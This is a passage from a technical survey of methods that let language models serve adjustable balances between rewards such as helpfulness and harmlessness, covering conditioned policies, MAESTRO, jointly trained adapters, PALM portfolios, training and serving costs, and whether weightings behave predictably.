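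Most later methods write the weighting in the prompt, which needs no change to the network. *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead converts the weighting into a vector and adds it to the network's last hidden state, just before the linear layer that produces the logits. Because the vector depends only on the weighting, changing the weighting shifts a given token's logit by the same amount at every position in every answer. The method can make "sorry" more likely everywhere, but it can't make it more likely only at the start of a reply. Even so, its fronts on small Qwen3 models were mostly level with or outside those of rewarded soups.

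### Shares in the prompt: MO-ODPO and MOC

Gupta and colleagues' method, MO-ODPO, draws a weighting, samples two answers to the same prompt, and scores each with the scalarised reward. It marks the higher-scoring answer as preferred and applies direct preference optimisation to the pair. They trained PaLM 2 models to be helpful and harmless, and to summarise Reddit posts with one reward for comprehensiveness and another for factual consistency.

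The resulting fronts dominated those of rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context and a prompt-conditioned policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. They did not dominate the front from merging experts that Gupta and colleagues had trained with the same preference method. That front was the widest and reached the highest score on each single objective, but its intermediate trade-offs were worse. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the experts, which did badly on the objective they hadn't trained on. The comparison is fair on compute, since the conditioned policy trained for two epochs and each of the two experts for one. But Gupta and colleagues didn't train a separate policy for each weighting, so the results don't show how far any of the methods fell short of that benchmark.

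Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was not used in training, also compared answers at the 80/20 and 20/80 weightings. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3% to 15% higher than the other methods', with the smallest margin over the other prompt-conditioned policy.

When Lee and colleagues tried MO-ODPO on LLaMA-2-7B with small adapters, the front was still collapsed around one point after four epochs. They attribute this to their setting. If one of the two sampled answers is better on both objectives, it wins under every weighting, so the policy can't learn from that pair how its answers should change with the weighting. The method therefore needs a starting model whose answers already trade one objective off against the other.

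*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents MOC, which treats the shares as target scores, whereas a plain weighted sum uses them only to set how much one reward counts against another. MOC maximises the scalarised reward but also penalises the distance between the policy's normalised scores and the shares, so at 70/30 the scores should be near 0.7 and 0.3. The penalty also applies when a score exceeds its target by more than a set tolerance, so the method may give up some reward for predictability.

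In a toy problem, an agent controls a fisherman who can either fish or gather wood. Policies trained on weighted sums tended to do nearly all of one or the other. Theory predicts this kind of jump where a Pareto front is flat. MOC's solutions lay along the front, close to the requested proportions.

On a Llama 2 model, MOC had a hypervolume of 14.2 for humour and helpfulness, against 6.8 for per-weighting training and 6.1 for rewarded soups. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the figures were 10.2, 9.0 and 8.9. Per-weighting training was at a disadvantage because its front had only five points, but rewarded soups had eleven, the same as MOC, so the number of points can't explain MOC's lead over it. The MOC policy also handled weightings between the eleven it had trained on, with no obvious loss of quality.

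### The best sampling for one pair is the worst for another

Most of these methods draw weightings from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_i$ per objective. For two objectives, (1, 1) makes all weightings equally likely, so 40% of draws fall between 30/70 and 70/30. That share rises to about 80% with (5, 5) and drops to 26% with (0.5, 0.5), because most draws then heavily favour one objective.

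Gupta and colleagues found that the right setting depends on the task. For helpfulness and harmlessness, sampling weightings near the ends gave a policy with only two behaviours, one helpful and one harmless. For summaries, sampling near the middle gave almost the same behaviour at every weighting.

Lee and colleagues found a similar reversal between two pairs of objectives on a single dataset, HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an assistant. They trained the same policy with (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (5, 5). The (5, 5) setting was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the front collapsed. The two teams used different base models and training algorithms, and both found that harmlessness and helpfulness need plenty of training on weightings near the middle, so this looks like a property of the objectives.

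One explanation is that refusing and answering are both easy to learn, so training mostly on extreme weightings does little to teach a policy to give careful partial answers. With humour, a single style of reply may score fairly well on both rewards, and training mostly on balanced weightings does little to move the policy away from it. Neither team tested this explanation.

A developer can search for a good setting, as Gupta and colleagues did, but each trial requires a training run, and the number of settings grows with the number of objectives.

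### MAESTRO: training against the worst-served weightings

MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues released in October 2026, adjusts the distribution during training. Its objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big].$$

Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to maximise the reward, while an adversary chooses the Dirichlet parameters $\alpha$ to minimise it.

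Max-min training maximises the lowest reward because an average can hide a badly served group. Suppose a change to the policy lowers the reward by half a point at the worst-served tenth of weightings and raises it by half a point at the rest. The average rises by 0.4, so ordinary training would make the change, but max-min training would not, because the lowest reward falls by 0.5. The adversary picks a distribution over weightings because a single worst weighting could jump from one end of the range to the other between updates.

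Each round has two steps. For the adversary's step, the method draws eight weightings from the current distribution, pairs them with eight prompts, and scores the policy's answers. Let $R_j$ be the weighted score of answer $j$ and $b$ the average of the eight. (These scores are the smoothed ranks described earlier.) Then

$$\hat g_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} (R_j - b)\big(\log w_{j,i} - \mathbb{E}[\log w_i]\big), \qquad \alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta \hat g_i},$$

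where $w_{j,i}$ is the share of objective $i$ in weighting $j$, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1 for two objectives. The second bracket is positive when objective $i$ has a larger share than usual. If those weightings receive poor answers, $\hat g_i$ is negative and $\alpha_i$ grows, which makes such weightings more common.

The same rule can move the sampling towards the middle. Under (1, 1), the logarithm of a share averages −1. At 50/50 it is −0.69 for both objectives, which is above the average, so poor answers there raise both parameters and concentrate the distribution around the centre.

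In the second step, the method draws 64 prompts with weightings from the updated distribution and trains the policy on the plain scalarised reward. Each prompt contains the weighting as percentages and a short description of each objective. Training uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much one update can change the probability of an answer. A separate estimator for each objective predicts the expected score. The method weights the differences between actual and predicted scores by each objective's share and combines them into one signal.

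The adversary selects weightings where the policy's reward is low, which aren't necessarily those where it falls furthest short of the best possible reward. The best possible reward is usually lower in the middle of the range of weightings than at the ends, as in the first table of invented policies, so the adversary would move to the middle even if the policy were perfect.

Lee and colleagues argue that the adversary concentrates on conflicts in the interior, yet (5, 5), which also concentrates weight there, was the worst fixed choice for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed choices on both pairs. This may be because it starts from a uniform distribution and shifts gradually, but none of their plots tracks $\alpha$ through a run. They describe the adversary's update as a heuristic, not an exact gradient of the max-min objective.

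### MAESTRO's results

The tests used LLaMA-2-7B on HH-RLHF, on Reddit summaries, and on BeaverTails, a dataset made up largely of harmful questions. For BeaverTails and Reddit, Lee and colleagues report four metrics over five random seeds: hypervolume, the average scalarised reward over the eleven weightings, the lowest of those rewards, and the gap between the highest and lowest. The table shows hypervolume and the lowest reward, and higher is better for both. Hypervolumes are comparable only within a column.

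| Method | Harmless–helpful: hypervolume | Lowest | Humour–helpful: hypervolume | Lowest | Reddit: hypervolume | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 | 0.92 | −0.27 |
| Bone Soup | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 | 1.47 | −0.18 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 | 1.32 | −0.24 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 | 0.79 | −0.62 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 | 1.48 | −0.28 |

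On BeaverTails, MAESTRO came first on all four metrics for both pairs, with a large improvement at the worst-served weighting. Lee and colleagues describe MAESTRO as comparable to Bone Soup on humour and helpfulness, but it was clearly ahead over five seeds. On Reddit, it tied with Bone Soup on hypervolume and had a lower average reward than both Bone Soup and Panacea.

The Reddit result probably reflects the objectives. Lee and colleagues scored the starting model's answers with both reward models and counted how often the two ranked a pair of answers the same way. Chance agreement would be 50%. The harmlessness and helpfulness rewards agreed on 26% of pairs, which indicates strong conflict, and the Reddit rewards agreed on 44%. With another summary reward, MAESTRO's front shrank to a single point, and even per-weighting training spread out only slightly. Comparing the rankings needs no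 training, so a developer can use it to estimate in advance whether a range of weightings is worth offering.

Only the plotted fronts include the baseline of training a separate policy for each weighting. There, MAESTRO matches or exceeds the separate policies with about a tenth of the training. Where MAESTRO does better, the separate runs probably stopped short of their optimum, and MAESTRO's single policy may have benefited from training on related weightings.

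The descriptions in the prompt may also have helped, since the front lost coverage at the extremes without them. Because the reference policy is given the same prompt, the KL penalty doesn't penalise any change that the instructions alone produce. That change is small, since the model's outputs barely changed with the percentages before training.

Lee and colleagues ran Bone Soup without its final enlargement step because the released code tuned that step on data that overlapped with the training set. Bone Soup's recommended share, $b = 0.6$, made the front collapse in these experiments, so they used 0.7. MAESTRO still had a better front than Bone Soup at each of three learning rates.

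In another test, a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness was asked for different balances of humour and helpfulness, and a policy trained on humour and helpfulness was asked for different balances of harmlessness and helpfulness. The policies covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model did with the same prompts. Only half of each request was new, because both pairs include helpfulness, but the result suggests that training had taught the policies to act on percentages in general.

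### Adapters trained together

In November 2026 a method appeared that belongs to both families. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, give each objective its own adapter and add the adapters in proportion to the shares:

$$W(w) = W_0 + c \sum_i w_i\, B_i A_i.$$

Here $W_0$ is a frozen matrix of the base model, $B_i A_i$ is the change from adapter $i$, and $c$ is a constant. The formula is the same as for merging experts, but here the adapters are trained together. In each training step, a sampled weighting mixes the adapters, and the mixed model generates eight answers to a prompt. The same weighting combines the rewards, and the combined reward is used to update all the adapters in use. Training starts at 50/50 and gradually includes more extreme weightings.

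The mixtures still lie on a straight line between two sets of parameters, so the main limit of merging remains, but the method can choose a better line. In the earlier example with two parameters, the experts were at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and their equal merge scored 0.75, while the best possible score was 0.778. Choosing the two endpoints to maximise the average scalarised reward over all weightings moves them to about (−0.08, 0.15) and (0.85, 1.08). The equal mixture then scores 0.775, which closes about 90% of the gap, and each endpoint scores only 0.012 lower on its own objective.

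Karouzos and Aletras tested four models on helpfulness and harmlessness, and on school mathematics problems with rules for the answer's format. The table shows hypervolume, where higher is better. The last column is for a form of per-weighting training that uses five weightings instead of eleven.

| Task and model | Joint adapters | Shares in prompt | Plain merging | Hierarchical experts | Five separate policies |
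|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful–harmless, Olmo 3 7B | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Helpful–harmless, Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Helpful–harmless, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Helpful–harmless, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Maths–format, Olmo 3 7B | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Maths–format, Qwen3-4B | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
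| Maths–format, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Maths–format, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Joint adapters and plain merging make the cleanest comparison because both use two adapters of the same size and the same formula, and they differ mainly in whether the adapters trained together. Joint training did better in all eight rows, although it used half as many sampled answers. An adapted version of hierarchical experts did better still on Olmo 3.

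(The first row needs care. The five separate policies should include the two experts used for merging, yet the merges range over almost three points of helpfulness and the five policies over only half a point.)

A third task was to rewrite comments to remove personal clues while keeping the wording. On the 9B model, the standard version of the method did worse than plain merging. That version divides each reward by its spread among the answers to a prompt, which changes how much each objective counts. Without this step, the joint adapters had the best front on both models tested.

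The weighting sets both the mixture and the reward, and an ablation on Qwen3.5-9B tested the two uses separately. When both varied in training, moving from one extreme weighting to the other changed helpfulness by up to 1.93 points. That range shrank to 0.12 when the mixture varied but the reward stayed at 50/50, because every mixture learned the same balance. It shrank to 0.14 when the reward varied but the mixture stayed at 50/50, because a single mixture received conflicting targets.

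Writing the weightings in the prompt worked less well here than MAESTRO's results would suggest. It did worse than plain merging in all four mathematics rows and on Olmo 3 in the other task. The prompts may be partly responsible, since they used labels such as "ifeval_constraint" for the objectives without explaining them. But results from conditioned policies also seem hard to reproduce in other laboratories. MO-ODPO collapsed when Lee and colleagues rebuilt it, and when Karouzos and Aletras trained Qwen3-4B with MOC, its hypervolume was lower than the untrained model's. No rival team has yet tested MAESTRO or the joint adapters in this way.

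### Merging against a combined reward, reconsidered

A conditioned policy is trained on a combined reward in one run and still lets users choose the weighting afterwards, so merging is no longer the only practical way to offer that choice.

Merging still has an advantage that these experiments don't measure. Different teams can train experts at different times, and adding an objective takes one more run. Training a conditioned policy requires having every reward model during the same run, and adding an objective usually means training again.

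Joint adapters merge parameters when a user asks for a balance, but they learn from a scalarised reward, so they fit neither of the old categories. The stronger methods differ from the others in that training optimises the policy at many balances, not only at the extremes. The gain from joint training over plain merging supports this more directly than MAESTRO's lead does, because the methods differ in fewer other ways.

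### What the reward models leave out

As in the merging experiments, the reward models used to train a policy were usually also used to score it. The humour classifier that Lee and colleagues used scores short, casual replies higher than long explanations. Their prompt accordingly describes humour as being brief, asking quick questions or adding playful asides. A policy can therefore move along the whole front from helpfulness to humour by writing shorter replies, even if it makes no jokes.

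The rewriting task has the same weakness, because the Qwen3-8B model that supplied the training reward also judged whether a comment still revealed its author's age or occupation. A policy may simply have learned what this judge overlooks. Karouzos and Aletras warn that the scores do not show that rewriting protects against someone trying to infer those details.

Max-min training aims to raise the lowest score across weightings, which doesn't necessarily help the users who are served worst. For much of the run, the adversary can choose a balance that no user would request. The weightings also can't express a preference for a quality that has no reward model, such as whether an answer admits uncertainty. The lowest score on the grid can therefore rise while answers get worse for someone who cares about that quality.

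## Measurements of cost: training, storage, serving and checking

Papers in this field usually justify a method by how few resources it needs, and usually measure this by counting training runs. Training a separate policy for each weighting, in steps of ten percentage points, takes 11 runs for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Merging takes one run per objective, and a policy conditioned on the weighting takes one run in total. Halving the step raises the counts for separate training to 21, 231 and 10,626 but doesn't change the counts for the other two methods.

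Even these counts depend on which models a developer already has. Li and colleagues count no trained models for rewarded soups, logit mixing and their own hierarchical experts, because they take the single-objective experts as given. Shi and colleagues count one trained model per objective for rewarded soups and logit mixing. The first count applies to a developer who can download the experts, and the second to one who has to train them.

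### GPU hours on one task

Lee and colleagues measured training time for six methods, all on an A100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. They used each method to train LLaMA-2-7B with adapters on BeaverTails, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives. The last column gives the hours per run.

| Method | Runs | GPU hours | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-weighting training | 11 | 101.94 | 9.27 |
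| Rewarded soups | 2 | 18.53 | 9.27 |
| Bone Soup | 2 | at least 18.78 | at least 9.39 |
| Rewards-in-Context | several stages | 20.12 | |
| Panacea | 1, with extra epochs | 20.37 | |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 | 8.95 |

Each run takes almost exactly as long with per-weighting training as with rewarded soups, so the gap between 102 hours and 19 comes from the number of runs. A developer who wants only two weightings would need about the same training time with either method.

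The table has no row for the simplest plan, one run on a fixed weighting, but it would take about 9.3 hours. That is half the cost of merging and within 4% of MAESTRO, the cheapest method in the table. Merging therefore saves compute only for a developer who wants to offer several balances. (MAESTRO generates eight extra answers for its adversary with every 64 it trains on, so its small lead over an ordinary run probably comes from shorter answers or normal variation in running time.)

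These hours cover the final runs and little else. The per-run figure is the same for eleven runs as for two, so the hours exclude shared work such as the supervised fine-tuning that comes before reward training. They also leave out tuning. Bone Soup's search for the best reward mixture tries three values for a fifth of the usual steps, which for two experts adds about 1.2 runs, or 11 GPU hours. That may be why Lee and colleagues write "at least". A conditioned policy with a fixed sampling distribution also needs tuning, and a developer who tries three distributions uses more compute than training two experts would take. MAESTRO avoids the search over distributions.

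The relative compute each method needs also changes with the implementation. Agnihotri reports that RLHF took 5.1 hours on three workers (15.3 worker-hours) and Rewards-in-Context took 3.4 hours on two (6.8 worker-hours). But Lee and colleagues found that Rewards-in-Context used more than twice as much compute as one reinforcement learning run. The main stage of Rewards-in-Context is supervised, so its compute depends heavily on how many steps a developer chooses to train for.

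### Choosing which weightings to train

The figure of 102 hours assumes that a developer trains at all eleven weightings. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, question that assumption. A policy trained for 50/50 is usually still a good policy for 55/45, so a few well-chosen runs might serve everyone. Their algorithm, PALM, looks for a small portfolio of policies $P$ such that for every weighting $w$, at least one policy $\pi$ in $P$ satisfies

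$$J_w(\pi) \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{opt}(w) - \delta.$$

Here $J_w$ is the scalarised reward, minus a KL penalty if there is one, and $\mathrm{opt}(w)$ is the best value the training procedure can reach at $w$. The tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ limit the relative and absolute loss.

PALM starts by building a grid of candidate weightings, without yet training at any of them. It spaces them more closely near the ends, where an even grid would be too coarse. For a user at 95/5, the nearest weighting on an even grid with steps of ten could be 90/10, which doubles the smaller share. To build its grid, PALM sets one objective's importance to 1, gives each of the others a value from a list that grows by a constant factor, and divides each by the total. One of its grids for two objectives has 25 weightings, beginning with 100/0, 99/1 and 98.5/1.5. The steps widen towards the middle,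 where the weightings are 68/32, 58/42 and 50/50.

The second stage is a search that trains new policies only where needed. After each run, PALM scores the new policy on every objective and uses simple arithmetic to calculate its scalarised reward at every weighting in the grid. PALM then sets an upper limit on the scalarised reward a new run could achieve at each weighting. The most useful limit comes from convexity. Each policy's scalarised reward is linear in the weighting, and the optimum is the highest of all these lines. Between two weightings, the optimum can therefore never rise above the straight line that joins its values at those weightings.

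The invented policies from the start of the report show how this works. Suppose training at 100/0 gives policy A, which scores 4 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, and training at 0/100 gives policy C, which scores 1 and 4. The optimum is 4 at both ends, so at 50/50 it can be at most 4. A and C reach only 2.5 there, so PALM trains at 50/50 and gets policy B, which scores 3 on both. For a user who gives helpfulness two thirds of the weight, the optimum is now at most 3.33, and A and B both reach 3, which is 90% of that limit. No other weighting has a larger relative gap, so with a tolerance of 10% the search stops after these three runs. If no better policies exist, the real loss is zero, and the 10% only allows for policies that the search never looked for.

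PALM has two other limits. One is that the optimum can rise by no more than the largest possible total reward times the largest change in any share. The other applies when two weightings are close in relative terms. PALM uses the lowest of the three limits at each weighting, and always trains next at the weighting where the best existing policy misses the tolerance by the most.

In its last stage, PALM removes redundant policies. It first keeps the policy that serves the most weightings within the tolerance, then the one that serves the most of the remaining weightings, and continues until every weighting in the grid has a policy.

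### What the guarantee is worth

Kim and colleagues prove that the portfolio is never larger than the grid, which for $M$ objectives has at most

$$M\left(2 + \frac{2}{\mu}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{M-1}$$

weightings. Here $\alpha$ is the smallest non-zero value in the list, and each value is $1+\mu$ times the one before. For their largest experiment, which had four objectives, $\mu = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.09$, the formula gives about 71,000. The actual grid had 14,911 weightings. (The list has 16 values and at least one objective must take the top one, which leaves $16^4 - 15^4$ combinations.) The search trained 11 or 12 policies, depending on the random seed, and pruning left five. The bound was therefore too high by a factor of about 14,000, and it grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

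The guarantee on quality is just as loose at these settings. The proof then guarantees a minimum score of at most 0.6 times the optimum minus 0.72 times the largest possible total reward. The optimum can't exceed that total, so the guaranteed minimum is below zero. Kim and colleagues standardised the rewards to make the starting model average about zero, so a model with no reward training would already satisfy the guarantee. They also tuned the search and pruning tolerances separately, without enforcing all the algorithm's conditions. Finer grids would give a meaningful guarantee, but the evidence that five policies are enough comes from testing those policies.

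### How well a few policies cover the range

To test a portfolio, Kim and colleagues drew new weightings at random, obtained a policy for each, and compared that policy with the best one in the portfolio. The last two columns show the largest relative loss they found for PALM and for the same number of evenly spaced weightings.

| Objectives | Grid | Weightings tried | Policies kept | Largest loss, PALM | Largest loss, even spacing |
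|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity, helpfulness (mathematics) | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | 61 | 14 | 6 | under 0.01% | 1.0% |
| Four HelpSteer qualities | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

Only the first and last rows involve training a policy for each weighting tried. The middle rows mix the logits of already trained experts, so trying a weighting means generating answers and scoring them.

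The HelpSteer result is the most striking, though the grid of 14,911 flatters it. An ordinary grid in steps of ten has 286 weightings for four objectives, and PALM's dozen runs come to about 4% of that. Because of how Kim and colleagues standardised these rewards, a loss of 6.8% means roughly that the worst-served user in the test gets 93% of the possible improvement over the starting model. The test used 50 weightings, which is not many for four objectives, and a user between them could fare worse. (Each one needed its own trained policy, so checking the portfolio took far more runs than building it.)

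The comparison with even spacing favours PALM because PALM chose its five policies from 11 or 12, while the evenly spaced set had only five to begin with. Kim and colleagues also ran the same search and pruning on an even grid, with a similar number of runs, and coverage was generally worse than with PALM's grid. So part of PALM's advantage comes from where it places its candidates.

The number of runs depends strongly on the tolerance. On the mathematics task, a search with a tolerance of about 5% stopped after three runs in all five repetitions. With zero tolerance, it used 6 to 13 of the 13 weightings in the grid. This task has little trade-off to cover, since a single policy came within 8% of the best at every weighting tested. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the best single policy lost 44% at its worst weighting, and using two policies cut the worst loss to 5%.

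Correlated objectives further reduce the resources needed. HelpSteer's reward model scores 19 qualities, and Kim and colleagues chose the four that overlapped least: coherence, safety, code readability and a general quality score. When they tested the same portfolios on weightings over all 19, the losses grew only moderately.

This weakens the usual argument for merging, which compares a few experts with one run for every preference. The realistic alternative is about three to twelve runs. At the rate measured by Lee and colleagues, three runs would take 28 GPU hours, against 19 for two merged experts and 102 for the full grid. Merging still needs fewer runs, but a developer might well accept the extra GPU time so that every policy is trained for a balance close to the one it will serve. Kim and colleagues did not compare their trained portfolios with merged experts, so nobody knows which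 covers the range better for the same number of runs.

When logit mixing was tested with three objectives and 200 random weightings, the best of six preset mixes scored practically as well as a mix made for each exact weighting. By this measure, users would lose almost nothing if the developer replaced continuous control with six settings.

### Storage

Rame and colleagues gave memory as one reason why training a separate model for each reward weighting does not scale. This is true when each model is stored as a full copy. LLaMA-2-7B takes about 13.5 GB at two bytes per parameter, so eleven copies take 148 GB and two experts take 27 GB.

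Adapters need much less storage than full copies of a model. Lee and colleagues use adapters of rank 64, so each change to a matrix is the product of two matrices, one with 64 columns and the other with 64 rows. Applied to the four attention matrices in every layer, such an adapter has about 67 million parameters and takes up 0.13 GB. Eleven adapters need 1.5 GB in addition to a single copy of the base model, and even 1,001 would take up no more space than ten full copies. For most developers who train with adapters, storage is therefore no longer a reason to prefer merging.

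### Serving

A merged network takes the same resources to run as any other network of its size, but serving many users who want different merges is harder. A server saves time by processing requests in a batch, because it can then load each parameter from memory once for the whole batch. Requests for different merges can't share a batch this way, and each merged network takes up its own space in memory.

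Adapters solve this problem too. Li and colleagues leave the experts unmerged and compute each layer's output as

$$W_0\,x + \sum_i w_i\, B_i A_i\, x,$$

where $W_0$ is the base model's matrix, $B_i A_i$ is the change made by expert $i$, and $w_i$ is its share. The result is the same as merging those changes into the matrix first. But the expensive product $W_0 x$ no longer depends on the weighting, so one batch can hold users with any mixture of preferences. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, each adapter of rank 64 adds about 3% to the arithmetic.

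Logit mixing needs a full pass through every expert for every token. Shi and colleagues reduce its memory demands by keeping the experts as adapters on one base model or by spreading them over several machines. Neither method removes the extra passes, because the experts' internal states diverge after the first adapted layer. Each expert also needs its own cache of the conversation so far. For LLaMA-2-7B, this cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or 1 GB per expert for a conversation of 2,000 tokens. Rame and colleagues found that combining predictions gave better image captions than merging parameters, but they did not count this against merging because running two networks takes twice the computation of running one.

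These passes soon use more compute than any saved in training. One epoch on BeaverTails generates at most 3.8 million tokens. Training takes the equivalent of perhaps 10 to 14 passes per token, including the reference policy and four rounds of updates. A second expert therefore uses as much compute as a whole training run once the service has given 300,000 to 420,000 answers of similar length. This is a rough estimate, but a popular chatbot would give that many answers within a day.

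A model can produce separate predictions for each objective without the extra passes. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a model with one shared body and a small output layer for each objective, and reports little overhead from combining two of these layers. Agnihotri uses a similar design, in which the user names one objective as primary. But developers have to train the shared body on all objectives together, so they can't assemble such a model from finished experts.

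Serving costs also depend on engineering unrelated to the choice of method. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment* includes a procedure that generates five candidates for each step of an answer and keeps the best. The procedure ran more than four times as fast when it kept the model's internal state between steps instead of reprocessing the whole text. This difference is larger than the one between merging two experts and mixing their logits.

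A conditioned policy is the easiest to serve because one ordinary model handles each user's request in a single pass. MAESTRO's instructions add about sixty words to each prompt. They begin with the weighting, so a server can't reuse its processed copy of them for users with different weightings, but processing them again takes little compute.

### Changing the objectives later

If a developer who has covered helpfulness and harmlessness adds humour, the grid grows from 11 weightings to 66. The 11 existing policies still cover the weightings where humour has no weight, so the developer needs 55 new runs, or about 510 GPU hours at the measured rate. Plain merging needs one new expert, which takes about 9 GPU hours. In their captioning experiments, Rame and colleagues added experts one at a time, up to five, and each addition widened the range of rewards that the averaged model handled well.

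Bone Soup lacks this advantage because each of its experts trains on a mixture of all the rewards. Adding a third reward changes every mixture, so it requires three new runs.

Li and colleagues mark conditioned policies as needing retraining when an objective is added. If a third objective does not lengthen the training run, retraining the conditioned policy takes about as much compute as training the one new expert that merging would need. The bigger disadvantage is that the retrained policy may behave differently at the old balances between objectives, so earlier safety tests no longer apply. Plain merging leaves the old experts and all their merges unchanged.

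When the base model changes, the order reverses. Each expert depends on the parameters it started from, so merging five objectives takes five new training runs, while a conditioned policy takes one. Developers who replace their base model more often than they add objectives should therefore need fewer runs with a conditioned policy.

Merging also lets the experts train at the same time, in different places, on data that their owners never share, which is an advantage that GPU hours don't measure. For a group of hospitals with private records, this could matter more than the number of runs.

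### Checking every policy on offer

Scoring a policy with reward models takes little compute compared with training it. In the HelpSteer experiment, Kim and colleagues scored 400 answers from each policy, after using almost 40,000 to train it, so automatic evaluation added about 1% to the number of generated answers. Human checking takes much more work. Kim and colleagues cite human review and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, as a reason to keep the portfolio small. A team that spends two weeks on each policy can check five in ten weeks, but would need 22 weeks to check eleven.

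A trained policy behaves the same way whatever weighting led a user to it, so its test results apply to everyone who gets it. With merging and conditioning, tests at 60/40 and 70/30 don't show how the model behaves at 65/35. Rame and colleagues suggest that experts trained on carefully inspected rewards could set the limits of personalisation. If linear mode connectivity held for a safety score, every merge would score at least as well as the weighted average of its experts. But a score averaged over many answers would hardly change if one in ten thousand were dangerous, and red-teaming is meant to find those rare answers.

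The practical solution is to offer only presets. A developer can pick six merges or six weightings of a conditioned policy, test each one thoroughly and refuse requests for any others. Checking then takes the same amount of work for every method. Presets also remove most of merging's advantage in flexibility over a small set of trained policies, so the main remaining argument for merging is that it requires less training.

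### The cheapest approach for each need

| Need | Cheapest approach | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One balance for everybody, known in advance | One run on a fixed weighting | About 9 GPU hours, and one policy to test |
| Many balances, with every reward model available | Conditioned policy | About the cost of one run, and one model to serve |
| Many balances, with finished experts from the same base model | Parameter merging | No new training, and one pass per token |
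| Experts of different sizes with the same vocabulary | Logit mixing | Parameter merging can't combine them |
| New objectives added one at a time | Parameter merging | One new run each, with the old policies unchanged |
| Frequent changes of base model | Conditioned policy | One new run instead of one per objective |
| Training data that can't leave their owners | Parameter merging | Each owner trains an expert separately |
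| A few balances, each with a policy trained close to it | Portfolio chosen by PALM | 3 to 13 runs in its training experiments, instead of a full grid |

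## Tests of interpretability: whether the weighting predicts the behaviour

Advocates of keeping rewards separate often call the approach interpretable, which can mean any of three things: people can see the available trade-offs before choosing one, a stated weighting such as 70% helpfulness produces the behaviour that the person who chose it expects, or an auditor can trace a particular answer to the objective behind it. A method can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For instance, people can choose sensibly from a menu of sample answers even if the percentages attached to the answers are uninformative.

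### Choosing among finished policies, or inspecting one

Hayes and colleagues write that developers usually arrive at a combined reward by assigning numbers to outcomes, training, and changing the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. This is "semi-blind", because the developers see only the combinations they try and may miss a much better one. Rame and colleagues add that the resulting trade-offs are often poorly documented and reflect the expectations of a small group of annotators, mostly in the United States. They argue that merging makes personalisation explicit, and that letting users decide makes the process more transparent.

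One argument for a single published weighting is that outsiders can inspect it more easily than a continuum. If a company releases one policy and states its weighting, everyone who tests it tests the same thing. With a slider, a complaint about an answer is hard to interpret without knowing the setting that produced it. Kim and colleagues also doubt that users can pick a setting unaided. They imagine someone who cares three times as much about helpfulness as about harmlessness, asks for 75/25, and gets a policy that doesn't behave as that person intended.

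Both arguments are sound. Seeing several policies helps someone choose one for their own use, but someone checking what a company has released has an easier job if there is only one. A developer could help both by publishing scores and sample answers for every candidate and then releasing one.

### Monotonic and calibrated weightings

A weighting is monotonic if raising an objective's share never lowers that objective's average score. It is calibrated if the size of the change also matches what the user expects, for example if equal steps in the share produce equal steps in the score. The theory already shows that weightings are not calibrated in general, because the shape of the front determines the spacing of the scores.

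Monotonicity has better prospects. Suppose $\pi$ is the best policy when helpfulness has share $w$, and $\pi'$ is the best when it has a larger share $w'$. Each does at least as well as the other at its own weighting. Adding those two inequalities gives

$$(w'-w)\Big[\big(J_1(\pi')-J_1(\pi)\big)-\big(J_2(\pi')-J_2(\pi)\big)\Big]\ge 0,$$

where $J_1$ is helpfulness and $J_2$ is harmlessness. So helpfulness must change at least as favourably as harmlessness. If helpfulness fell, harmlessness would fall at least as far, and $\pi$ would beat $\pi'$ at every weighting, including the one where $\pi'$ is supposed to be best. With two objectives and exact optimisation, then, raising a share can't backfire.

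A KL penalty removes this guarantee. At the penalised optimum, the average of reward $r_1$ changes with its share at the rate

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_1,\; r_1-r_2)}{\beta},$$

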